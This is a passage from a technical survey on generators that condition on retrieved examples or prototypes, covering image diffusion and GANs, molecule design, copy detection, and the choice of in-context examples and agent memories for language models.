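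Casanova and colleagues also trained IC-GAN on a version of ImageNet with 5 to 1,280 images per category. At 256 pixels, it reduced FID from 28.1 to 20.6 for categories with more than 100 images and from 67.6 to 60.0 for those with fewer than 20. Prototypes therefore helped rare categories, but proportionally less than common ones. *Instance-Conditioned GAN Data Augmentation for Representation Learning* (2023) uses IC-GAN's images as extra training data.

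### Diffusion with a separate store

Blattmann, Rombach and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Parametric Neural Image Synthesis*, gave neighbours to a diffusion model. Such a model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, and generates by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. Their version, RDM, has a store of 20 million image patches that are separate from the training set. For each training image $x$, it retrieves the $k$ stored patches with the closest CLIP vectors and trains the network $\epsilon_\theta$ to minimise

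$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\, t,\, \{\phi(y) : y \in N_k(x)\}\big)\right\|^2$$

where $z_t$ is an encoded version of $x$ with noise $\epsilon$ added at step $t$, $N_k(x)$ is the set of neighbours and $\phi(y)$ is a neighbour's CLIP vector. The main model uses four neighbours and reads their vectors through attention.

Each vector has 512 numbers, so a million patches take up about 2 GB and the whole store about 41 GB. Finding 20 neighbours takes about a millisecond.

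RDM generates without a request by drawing a patch from the store and retrieving its neighbours. It is more likely to draw patches that were often neighbours of training images. Restricting the draw to the most frequent ones improves quality but reduces variety.

On ImageNet, RDM had a lower FID than ADM, a leading diffusion model that scored 26.2. RDM had 400 million trainable parameters, and ADM had 554 million. On face photographs, Blattmann and colleagues reported a variant of FID based on CLIP features, which was 1.92 for RDM and 2.63 for an ordinary diffusion model with the same number of parameters. But RDM's recall, the share of real images that resemble something the model generates, was 0.35, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary model. Some of this difference may come from restricting the draw to frequent patches.

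Results depend on what the store contains. A model trained on dog photographs did better with a small store of everyday photographs than a larger model did without retrieval, and it did better still with the store of 20 million patches. With a store of paintings, the results were worse than with no retrieval.

*PixARG* (2026) brings retrieved images into the diffusion process as pixels instead of CLIP vectors, which makes the method closer to editing a draft. The aim is faster, more realistic generation.

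### Replacing the store after training

Both systems can take prototypes from a new dataset without retraining. Casanova and colleagues tested this with COCO-Stuff, a set of photographs of everyday scenes. The FIDs here compare the generated images with the COCO-Stuff training images at 128 pixels:

| Generator trained on | Prototypes from | FID |
|---|---|---|
| COCO-Stuff | COCO-Stuff | 16.8 |
| ImageNet | COCO-Stuff | 8.5 |
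| ImageNet | ImageNet | 43.5 |

The last two rows use the same network, so the new prototypes account for the whole difference between them. The first two rows are less comparable because the ImageNet generator had 3.5 times as many parameters and about 16 times as many training images. A better architecture trained on COCO-Stuff scored 8.9, nearly as good as the transferred model.

RDM's store seems safer to replace when it is separate from the training data. Blattmann and colleagues trained one model with the 20 million patches as its store and another with its own ImageNet training set as the store, then swapped the stores. Precision, the share of generated images that look like real ones, rose from 0.69 to 0.81 for the first model and fell from 0.74 to 0.52 for the second. But the first model's recall fell from 0.55 to 0.39, which means its images became less varied.

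They also replaced the first model's store with 138,000 artworks, although the model had been trained on ImageNet. Its FID against the artworks was 21.5, compared with 24.8 for IC-GAN with the same replacement. The artworks successfully changed the style of the output. In a separate test with a store of cartoons, however, the model struggled to draw a giraffe, which was absent from its training images. Replacing the store can change what the generator produces, but the generator must still have learned how to draw it during training.

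CLIP gives matching captions and images similar vectors, so RDM can use a text prompt in place of its neighbours. This worked only when the model had been trained with neighbours. Blattmann and colleagues trained another model on each image's own CLIP vector, much like using a sentence as its own prototype. It produced poor images from text, with an FID of about 87. The main RDM scored 22.1, though it was also twice as large. Training on several neighbours apparently made the model better at handling conditions that match the target only loosely.

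### Learned prototypes instead of a store

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Diffusion*, proposed replacing the retrieval store with "prototypes", which are learned vectors rather than training examples. One network encodes each training image and assigns it to the nearest prototype, which then conditions a diffusion model. Extra loss terms pull each image's encoding towards its prototype and keep the prototypes apart. To generate an image, the system picks a prototype at random.

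The number of vectors equals the number of categories in the dataset. Their FIDs on three datasets were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion without prototypes | 18.45 | 28.47 | 48.22 |
| Prototypes learned beforehand | 11.70 | 15.20 | 31.00 |
| Prototypes learned jointly | 8.10 | 13.50 | 25.40 |
| One prototype per labelled category | 6.58 | 11.29 | 23.00 |

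On CIFAR-10, reducing the number of vectors from 10 to 3 raised FID to 11.90, while increasing it to 20 lowered FID only to 7.70. With ten vectors for 50,000 images, the vectors work more like category labels than neighbours, and using real labels gave better results.

Faye and colleagues state that their method matches retrieval in quality while using less memory and time. They report no measurements of memory or speed and no comparison with RDM, although a handful of vectors does take less space than 41 GB. Their images are small, at most 96 pixels wide. The results show that learned prototypes improve a compact diffusion model, but not whether they can replace a large store.

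### Molecules that partly meet the requirements

In drug design, a generated molecule has to satisfy measurable criteria, and researchers may know only a few molecules that do. *Retrieval-based Controllable Molecule Generation* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2022) introduces RetMol, which was built for this situation. RetMol represents molecules as strings of characters and uses an encoder-decoder pretrained on a very large molecule database.

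Given a molecule to improve, RetMol retrieves about ten others that meet the criteria. If too few meet all of them, it drops one criterion at a time. An attention module then combines the input's encoding with those of the retrieved molecules, giving the more useful ones more weight, and the decoder turns the result into a new molecule. Only the attention module needs training. It learns to predict the input's nearest neighbour from the input and its next-nearest neighbours, because reproducing the input wouldn't require the retrieved molecules. With this objective, 92% of generated molecules were distinct, compared with 67% when the module learned to reproduce its input.

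In each round, RetMol adds noise to the combined encoding, decodes several candidates and scores them with programs that predict their properties. The best candidate becomes the next input if it improves on the current one, and RetMol adds other good candidates to the store.

Wang and colleagues tested RetMol on a task with four criteria: predicted activity against each of two enzymes, resemblance to known drugs and ease of synthesis. RetMol succeeded 96.9% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the best earlier method. However, the store it retrieved from held about 700 molecules that already met all four criteria, so returning one of them unchanged would also have counted as a success. The share of its molecules that were novel, 86%, is therefore more informative than the success rate. When the stored molecules were active against only one of the two enzymes, success fell to 44.1%.

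The test with the fewest known molecules used 23 inhibitors of an enzyme that the COVID-19 virus needs. RetMol tried to strengthen the binding of the eight weakest while keeping each result similar to the original. Graph GA, which mutates and recombines molecules by fixed rules, was the comparison:

| Required similarity | Improved, RetMol | Improved, Graph GA | Average gain, RetMol | Average gain, Graph GA |
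|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 2.84 | 1.67 |

Gains are in kcal/mol, with failures counted as zero. Under the stricter limit, the average gains were nearly equal, and one of RetMol's five successes was a gain of only 0.09. Under the looser limit, RetMol had a clear advantage. All these figures come from computer simulations of binding, and nobody tested the molecules in a laboratory.

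*Molecule Generation with Fragment Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) introduces f-RAG, which retrieves pieces of molecules instead. It cuts each known molecule into two end pieces and a linker, and scores each piece by the average property value of the molecules that contain it. It then retrieves two high-scoring "hard" fragments, which must appear in the output, and several "soft" ones, which influence the missing piece only through attention. For example, if the hard fragments are two end pieces, f-RAG keeps both, and a pretrained model generates the linker while attending to known linkers.

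f-RAG had the best optimisation score on 12 of the 23 design tasks in a benchmark. It could evaluate up to 10,000 molecules per task, so the result doesn't show how well it works when fewer evaluations are possible. It also modifies its molecules with a genetic algorithm, which may account for part of the gain.

### Detecting copies

The main danger for all these generators is reproducing a stored or training example, as some dialogue editors did. A nearest-neighbour test checks for this by finding the training example closest to each output. For molecules, a common measure of closeness is Tanimoto (or Jaccard) similarity, the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number found in at least one of them. In the f-RAG experiments, a molecule counts as novel if its similarity to every training molecule is below 0.4.

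Casanova et al. and Blattmann et al. showed generated images beside their nearest training images, and the pairs differed visibly. These comparisons are direct evidence about retrieval-conditioned generators, but they cover only selected examples and do not measure how often the generators copy training images.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, use a numerical test. An image $\hat x$ counts as a copy if

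$$\frac{\|\hat x - x^{(1)}\|}{\|\hat x - x^{(2)}\|} < \frac{1}{3}$$

where $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$ are the nearest and second-nearest training images. Distances of 2 and 10 give a ratio of 0.2, which indicates a copy, while distances of 6 and 8 give 0.75. The test has a blind spot: if the training set contains the same image twice, a perfect copy is equally close to both and escapes detection.

### Copying when each image has its own condition

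Kim and Lee studied models without retrieval, in which each training image has a different condition, such as a low-resolution version of itself. Each condition is always paired with the same image, so a large enough network can minimise its loss by returning that image. Their analysis of a simplified network shows that copying occurs at smaller network sizes when the conditions are more informative.

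An experiment with 32,768 face photographs at 32 pixels confirmed this. A large network reproduced a training face when it was given an 8 × 8 version of that face. When it was given an 8 × 8 version of a new face, it generated new faces that were nearly identical to one another. When the condition came from a new face, copies made up less than 0.2% of the output in every setting except the one with 2 × 2 conditions, where they made up 1.9%. A test using only new conditions would therefore miss most of the copying.

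RDM resembles this setting because four neighbours may be enough to identify a training image almost uniquely. IC-GAN differs because each prototype has up to 50 correct images. But RDM receives its condition through attention, whereas Kim and Lee supplied theirs as an extra input alongside the noisy image. They leave open whether attention changes the outcome.

### Smoothing over several neighbours

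Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, explain copying in diffusion models generally. A model that fits its training objective perfectly moves a noisy image $x$ towards a weighted average of the training images $\mu_j$, with weights

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\|x - \mu_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}}{\sum_l e^{-\|x - \mu_l\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the current noise level. Suppose two training images are at squared distances of 100 and 104. At $\sigma = 2$, the nearer one has 62% of the weight. At $\sigma = 0.5$, it has 99.97%, and the process ends at that image. Real networks often avoid this because they learn a smoother function, in which several nearby images still count.

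One of their remedies divides the exponents by a temperature. In the example, a temperature of 8 reduces the nearer image's weight at $\sigma = 0.5$ to 73%. Too high a temperature would bring in distant images and make the result unrealistic. The other remedy removes the noise level from the network's inputs, which also lets more training images contribute. Zhou and colleagues report that both reduce copying while maintaining image quality. They didn't test retrieval-conditioned models, but IC-GAN's training on whole neighbourhoods may have a similar smoothing effect.

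A generator can also favour its training data without copying any one image. *Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) measures how similar a model's predictions during generation are to their 20 nearest training images, then subtracts the same figure for images held out of training. The difference grew with longer training and larger models, even though similarity to the held-out images didn't fall. The models used category labels as conditions, not retrieved neighbours. However, the paper's simplified analysis predicts that more specific conditions increase a related gap, between a model's errors on training and held-out images, and a set of neighbours is far more specific than a category.

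These 2026 studies give reasons to expect copying in retrieval-conditioned generators, but they do not report how often it happens. To measure that, a study would need to generate images from the neighbours of both training images and new images, then compare the outputs with the training set and the retrieval store.

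## Retrieved examples in the prompts of large language models

RDM can use neighbours because it was trained with them, but a large language model can use retrieved examples without such training. The system retrieves solved examples similar to the new request and puts them in the prompt, and the model writes the output with its parameters unchanged. Researchers call this in-context learning.

The language model receives the request and the retrieved examples together, as does the trained editor of Hashimoto and colleagues. But that editor was trained on neighbouring examples, while the language model was trained to continue text of all kinds, so it can draw on knowledge that the store lacks but can also ignore the examples. The prompt usually contains several examples, and the model can combine parts of them, as Akyürek and colleagues' editor combined two prototypes that together covered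 a target.

### Similar, varied or covering examples

Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, compared ways of choosing the examples. One of their questions comes from GeoQuery: "What is the most populous state through which the mississippi runs?" The correct formal query is

`largest_one(population_1(state(traverse_1(riverid("mississippi")))))`

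Leaving out the river's name, this query has four links between one function and the next. Suppose the prompt has room for three examples:

| Rule | Examples chosen | Links covered |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar | "Which states does the Mississippi run through?", "What states does the Mississippi run through?", "Which states does the Missouri run through?" | 2 of 4 |
| Varied | "Which states does the Mississippi run through?", "What is the most populous city in Texas?", "How long is the Missouri?" | 3 of 4 |
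| Covering | "Which states does the Mississippi run through?", "What is the most populous state?" | 4 of 4 |

The three most similar questions have the same formal query apart from the river's name, so two of them are redundant. The covering rule needs only two examples. In Levy and colleagues' real GeoQuery prompts, 24 similar examples contained an average of 306 distinct query fragments, while 24 covering examples contained an average of 505.

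Their rule for varied examples is a determinantal point process. In its standard form, the probability of choosing a pair of examples is proportional to

$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\, (1 - s^2)$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ measure how relevant each example is to the question and $s$ is the similarity between them. Two near-duplicates with relevance 1 and similarity 0.95 score 0.10. Replacing one of them with an example of relevance 0.7 and similarity 0.3 raises the score to 0.45. The formula rewards any difference, whether or not the new question needs it.

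Covering the needed fragments is harder because the correct query is unknown. Levy and colleagues train a T5 model to predict it and take the fragments from the predictions. Starting with the largest fragment, the system adds the most similar training example that contains it. It then discards every training example whose query differs from the chosen example's query only in names and numbers, and moves on to the next uncovered fragment. A simpler version covers the words of the question instead, so it doesn't need a predicted query.

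### Results with Codex

These experiments used Codex, an OpenAI model for code that is no longer available, with 24 examples per prompt. Besides GeoQuery, they included COVR-10, an artificial query language, and requests to a calendar assistant such as "Can you make a meeting with David Lax's reports?" The calendar test requests all combine scheduling with questions about who works for whom. The training set had either no such combinations or 32 of them. The table gives the percentage of queries that were exactly right:

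| Examples | GeoQuery, random split | GeoQuery, new templates | Calendar, 0 combinations | Calendar, 32 combinations | COVR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.7 | 49.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 69.4 |
| Most similar | 86.3 | 78.0 | 17.0 | 50.3 | 61.8 |
| Varied | 87.0 | 81.2 | 34.7 | 59.7 | 62.7 |
| Covering words | 89.0 | 82.1 | 35.3 | 69.7 | 78.1 |
| Covering fragments | 88.7 | 85.3 | 0.3 | 73.5 | 64.4 |

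In every column but the first, the test queries don't occur in the training set, so returning a retrieved query unchanged would score zero. Choosing examples to cover the fragments beat choosing them by similarity by 23 points on the calendar task with 32 combinations, but by only 2 on the random split, where a close match is usually available. Four covering examples worked about as well as 24 similar ones. With no combinations in the training set, T5 could not predict the fragments, and the method failed completely. Each score comes from three runs of 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

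Levy and colleagues also returned to a trained editor by fine-tuning T5 with examples in its input, but it copied too much from the examples. When they used the most similar examples in both training and testing, accuracy on new GeoQuery templates was 54.7%, compared with 83.8% for T5 without examples. Accuracy rose to 85.9% when they trained with less similar examples and tested with examples chosen for coverage. The dialogue editors also copied too much when their training prototypes were too close to the true reply.

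### Choosing examples one at a time

Long, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval*, train a retriever to take account of the examples it has already chosen. For a question $x$ and earlier choices $z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}$, the score of candidate $c$ is

$$E_c(c)^\top \left( E_x(x) + 0.1 \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} E_z(z_i) \right)$$

where $E_c$, $E_x$ and $E_z$ are three separate encoders that turn text into vectors. Training starts by imitation. For each training question, a program uses the correct query to build a chain of four examples, each covering as many of the remaining fragments as possible, and the retriever learns to make the same choices.

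Reinforcement learning then trains the retriever to select chains that help the language model. The retriever samples 32 chains for a question, and the language model writes a query from each chain. The reward is the Jaccard similarity between the fragments of the written query and those of the correct one. Training makes chains with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The tests used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with four examples per prompt. BM25, a standard search method, ranks texts by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The BERT row compares vectors from a pretrained network, and se² is an earlier method that also chooses examples in sequence. Scores are percentages of exactly correct queries, and the template and combination columns each average three splits:

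| Selection | GeoQuery, random split | New templates | New combinations | Longer queries | COVR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 72.1 | 37.4 | 46.0 | 27.9 | 1.7 |
| BERT | 77.5 | 38.7 | 50.5 | 29.1 | 25.1 |
| se² | 74.3 | 32.6 | 48.8 | 31.5 | 29.5 |
| Step by step, imitation only | 77.9 | 44.3 | 50.7 | 32.1 | 33.6 |
| Step by step, with reinforcement | 78.2 | 47.3 | 51.6 | 33.0 | 36.2 |
| Covering, given the correct query | 71.0 | 56.9 | 59.2 | 49.2 | 66.7 |

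Reinforcement learning added 3 points on new templates but less than 1 in the other GeoQuery columns, where a point is only about three questions. The last row shows how much better the choice of examples could be, but its method can't be used in practice because it requires the answer. Long and colleagues don't compare their retriever with the practical version of covering, which guesses the fragments, so the results don't show whether reinforcement learning improves on that simpler rule. Their retriever also can't use examples added after training, so it loses one of the advantages of a store.

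### Fine-tuning on the neighbours

A system can also use the neighbours to update the model's parameters instead of adding them to its prompt. *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a system that retrieves the neighbours of each test text from a huge database, briefly fine-tunes the model on them, and then makes its prediction. The hope is that a large enough database contains relevant training data for every text.

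Near-duplicates are a problem here too. Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time*, show that nearest-neighbour search tends to pick redundant texts, which can make the model worse. Their method, SIFT, picks texts that together most reduce uncertainty about the model's response.

A simple Gaussian model shows how a less similar text can be more useful than a duplicate. Suppose the answer has a variance of 1 before retrieval, and each text has independent noise with a variance of 0.1. A text whose content has a correlation of 0.9 with the answer lowers the variance to 0.26. Adding a second text with the same content lowers it only to 0.23. Adding instead a text with unrelated content and a correlation of just 0.4 with the answer lowers it to 0.12. Nearest-neighbour search would choose the duplicate, while a method like SIFT would choose the less similar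 text. On the Pile, a large and varied text collection, SIFT consistently beat nearest-neighbour selection.

A related experiment suggests that fine-tuning and prompting provide much the same benefit. Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, translated English into Efik, a Nigerian language, with Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned the model once for the whole test set, not separately for each sentence. Quality is measured by chrF++, which counts matching runs of characters and words on a scale of 0 to 100:

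| Fine-tuning data | No examples in prompt | 5 retrieved | 250 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 25.5 | 29.3 |
| 250 sentences selected by BM25 | 24.1 | 26.3 | 29.4 |
| All 1,012 sentences | 27.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |

Fine-tuning on 250 sentences added 4.3 points without examples in the prompt, but only 0.1 with 250 of them.

### Do stronger models still benefit?

Retrieved examples no longer help many models on school and competition mathematics. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave models eight worked solutions chosen by several retrieval methods. Qwen2.5 models generally did no better with these examples than with only an instruction to reason step by step. The examples did help weaker or older models, including Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B.

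Some of the apparent benefit of examples in earlier tests came from how answers were scored. A common scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer, but models without examples often put their answer in a box elsewhere. Examples led the models to end with the answer. When Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, the advantage of the examples disappeared.

Other tasks give a different picture. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Are These Modules Worth Their Cost?*, tested retrieval on 1,534 questions that models had to turn into SQL, the standard database language. Their best retriever for GPT-5.4 hides names specific to the database, so that it matches the form of a question and not its topic. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, tested logic puzzles with eight fixed examples that were not retrieved. Both scores are percentages of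 correct answers:

| Task | Model | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | GPT-4o-mini | 49.7 | 50.7 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.3 | 56.8 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.8 | 61.3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 61.3 | 63.7 |
| Hard logic puzzles | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3 | 75.0 |
| | Gemma 4 4B | 61.5 | 70.2 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| | Qwen3.5 9B | 73.3 | 71.5 |
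| | Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0 | 87.1 |

The SQL gain was largest for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four models, but it was only 37 more correct answers, and the run cost about a third more. On the logic puzzles, the larger model gained more than the smaller one in the Llama and Qwen families but less in the Gemma family.

The same model family can also behave differently on another task. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), two examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 by 0.34 but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's by 0.27, and Llama 4 Scout did worse with any number of examples than with none.

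Very recent models can still gain a lot from examples when the task is unfamiliar. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses artificial graphs whose nodes are fruit names, and asks which fruit is two steps to the right of another. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-6.1-Terra was over 80% accurate when given 32 examples, substantially better than without examples. The benefit therefore seems to depend more on whether the model can already do the task and produce the expected format than on how strong the model is.

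### Copying mistakes from the examples

A model that adapts an example may also adapt its errors. This matters most for agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, when they store their own past runs and retrieve them for later tasks. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three agents, mostly based on GPT-4o-mini. One answers questions about patient records, one plans a car's path and one identifies network attacks. All started with a small store and differed in what they added to it. The success rates were:

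| Runs added to the store | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only correct ones | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On the patient-record and driving tasks, the agent performed worse when it stored everything than when it stored nothing, even though a larger store offers closer matches. The more a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, and this also held for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The filter in the last row checks each run against the known answer, which a system in real use usually can't do. It removes hard tasks as well as errors, so copied mistakes don't account for all of the difference between the rows.

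Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B on text simulations of household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Retrieving past runs along with their outcomes raised the success rate by 5 to 23 points in all nine combinations of model and task. Adding general rules that the model had inferred from those runs made the rate lower than with past runs alone in seven of the nine. For Llama-4-Scout on the science tasks, the success rate was 9.4% with no memory, 20.0% with past runs and 7.2% with both runs and rules.

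Wang and colleagues suggest that a wrong rule leads to bad runs, from which the model infers the same wrong rule again. Their evidence is an association between earlier and later rules, which does not prove that one caused the other. To break the cycle, they write fresh guidance for each task from the stored runs and discard it afterwards. This beat retrieving the runs alone in all nine combinations.

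Even correctly labelled examples can lower a model's accuracy. Qiu and colleagues gave models 32 film reviews labelled positive or negative, then replaced them with negated versions such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", with the labels corrected to match. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing the reviews with irrelevant facts lowered accuracy much less, so the loss was not simply due to having fewer useful examples. The negated reviews barely affected the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models. A retriever that selects examples by word overlap would not screen out the negated reviews, since they shared 87% of their words with the originals.

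*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) addresses a similar problem in agents that act in an environment. A stored run may have succeeded under conditions that no longer hold, or may include actions that are now unavailable. The paper proposes keeping the run's structure and using fixed rules to repair the unusable actions before the run goes into the model's prompt, which amounts to a separate editing step.

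Errors matter less when there are many examples, since the correct ones can outweigh the wrong ones. *MIR-Bench* (2025) tested 15 models on finding the pattern in 64 or more examples, some with wrong answers, and found the models generally robust to these errors. The driving agent of Xiong and colleagues retrieved only one past run, so the prompt had no other runs to outweigh a mistake in it.

### Languages and formats with little pretraining data

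Examples should help most where the model learned least in pretraining. Lu and colleagues tested this with ten languages, including Oro from Nigeria and Tamazight from North Africa. These are average chrF++ scores for translation from English with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Examples in the prompt | Random | Retrieved with BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.4 | 36.7 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| 250 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
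| 1,000 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

Fifty retrieved examples worked as well as 250 random ones. Retrieval lost its advantage at 1,000 examples because the pool had only 1,012 sentences, so both methods selected nearly the same ones.

With 50 examples, retrieval added 7.2 points for Oro and 5.3 for Tamazight, but only 0.6 for Mauritian Creole, which is close to French, and 0.5 for Sudanese Arabic. These results fit the hypothesis. Anaang, another Nigerian language, is an exception, because it had the lowest score with random examples but gained only 1.8 points. For translating encyclopedia text, Bible verses worked less well as examples than encyclopedia sentences, and adding more verses sometimes made the translations worse.

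For very rare languages, a dictionary may be more useful than similar sentences. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to translate Manchu, a critically endangered language of Northeast China, into English. Dictionary entries raised BLEU from 3.1 to 7.6. Adding ten random sentence pairs raised it only to 7.7, and adding ten similar pairs instead raised it to 8.8.

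The pattern is similar for unfamiliar output formats. Codex had probably seldom seen the formal language used in the calendar task with 32 combinations, and its accuracy was 2.0% with random examples and 50.3% with similar ones. SQL is far more common, but models can still need examples to learn which version a task requires. In *LLMSQL* (2025), five examples raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20B from 47.3% to 71.8%. Without examples, many models wrote needlessly complex queries or used functions that the database didn't support. Larger models followed the written instructions well enough to depend less on examples.

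### Adapting an example or answering from memory

A correct output isn't enough to show that a model adapted a retrieved example, because the model may have been able to produce the answer without it. Cheng and colleagues tested this by replacing half of the words in the examples' worked solutions with "XXX". In most settings this had little effect on the performance of Qwen2.5 models, so they were probably solving the problems without adapting the examples.

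Pei and colleagues instead disguised Manchu so that models couldn't use prior knowledge of it. They replaced each vowel with the next vowel and each consonant with the next consonant, so that *amban* became *encep*, and made the same change in the dictionary entries and examples. Most models translated the disguised language only slightly worse, so they must have relied mainly on the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 had a larger drop. But the prompt included the dictionary as well as the similar sentences, so the test doesn't show how much of the models' performance came from adapting those sentences.

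Copied errors are just as hard to trace. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on completing code from real projects where programmers had once made mistakes. Of the bugs the models introduced, 44% were identical to the historical ones, which the models had probably learned from their training data. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that code models reproduced known bugs more often than the fixes, especially when their training data contained only the buggy version. If a retrieved example contains a well-known bug, the same bug in the output could come from the example or from the training data. Running the request again with the example corrected would help to show which.

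The test questions may also have been in the pretraining data. GeoQuery dates from 1996, and the mathematics and SQL benchmarks are public. If a model has memorised the answers, its score without examples is already high, which hides any benefit from retrieval. Examples might also help it recall a memorised answer, which would look like successful adaptation. The fruit graph experiment largely avoids this problem because its graphs are artificial, but it doesn't compare similar examples with random ones, so it can't show what retrieval adds.
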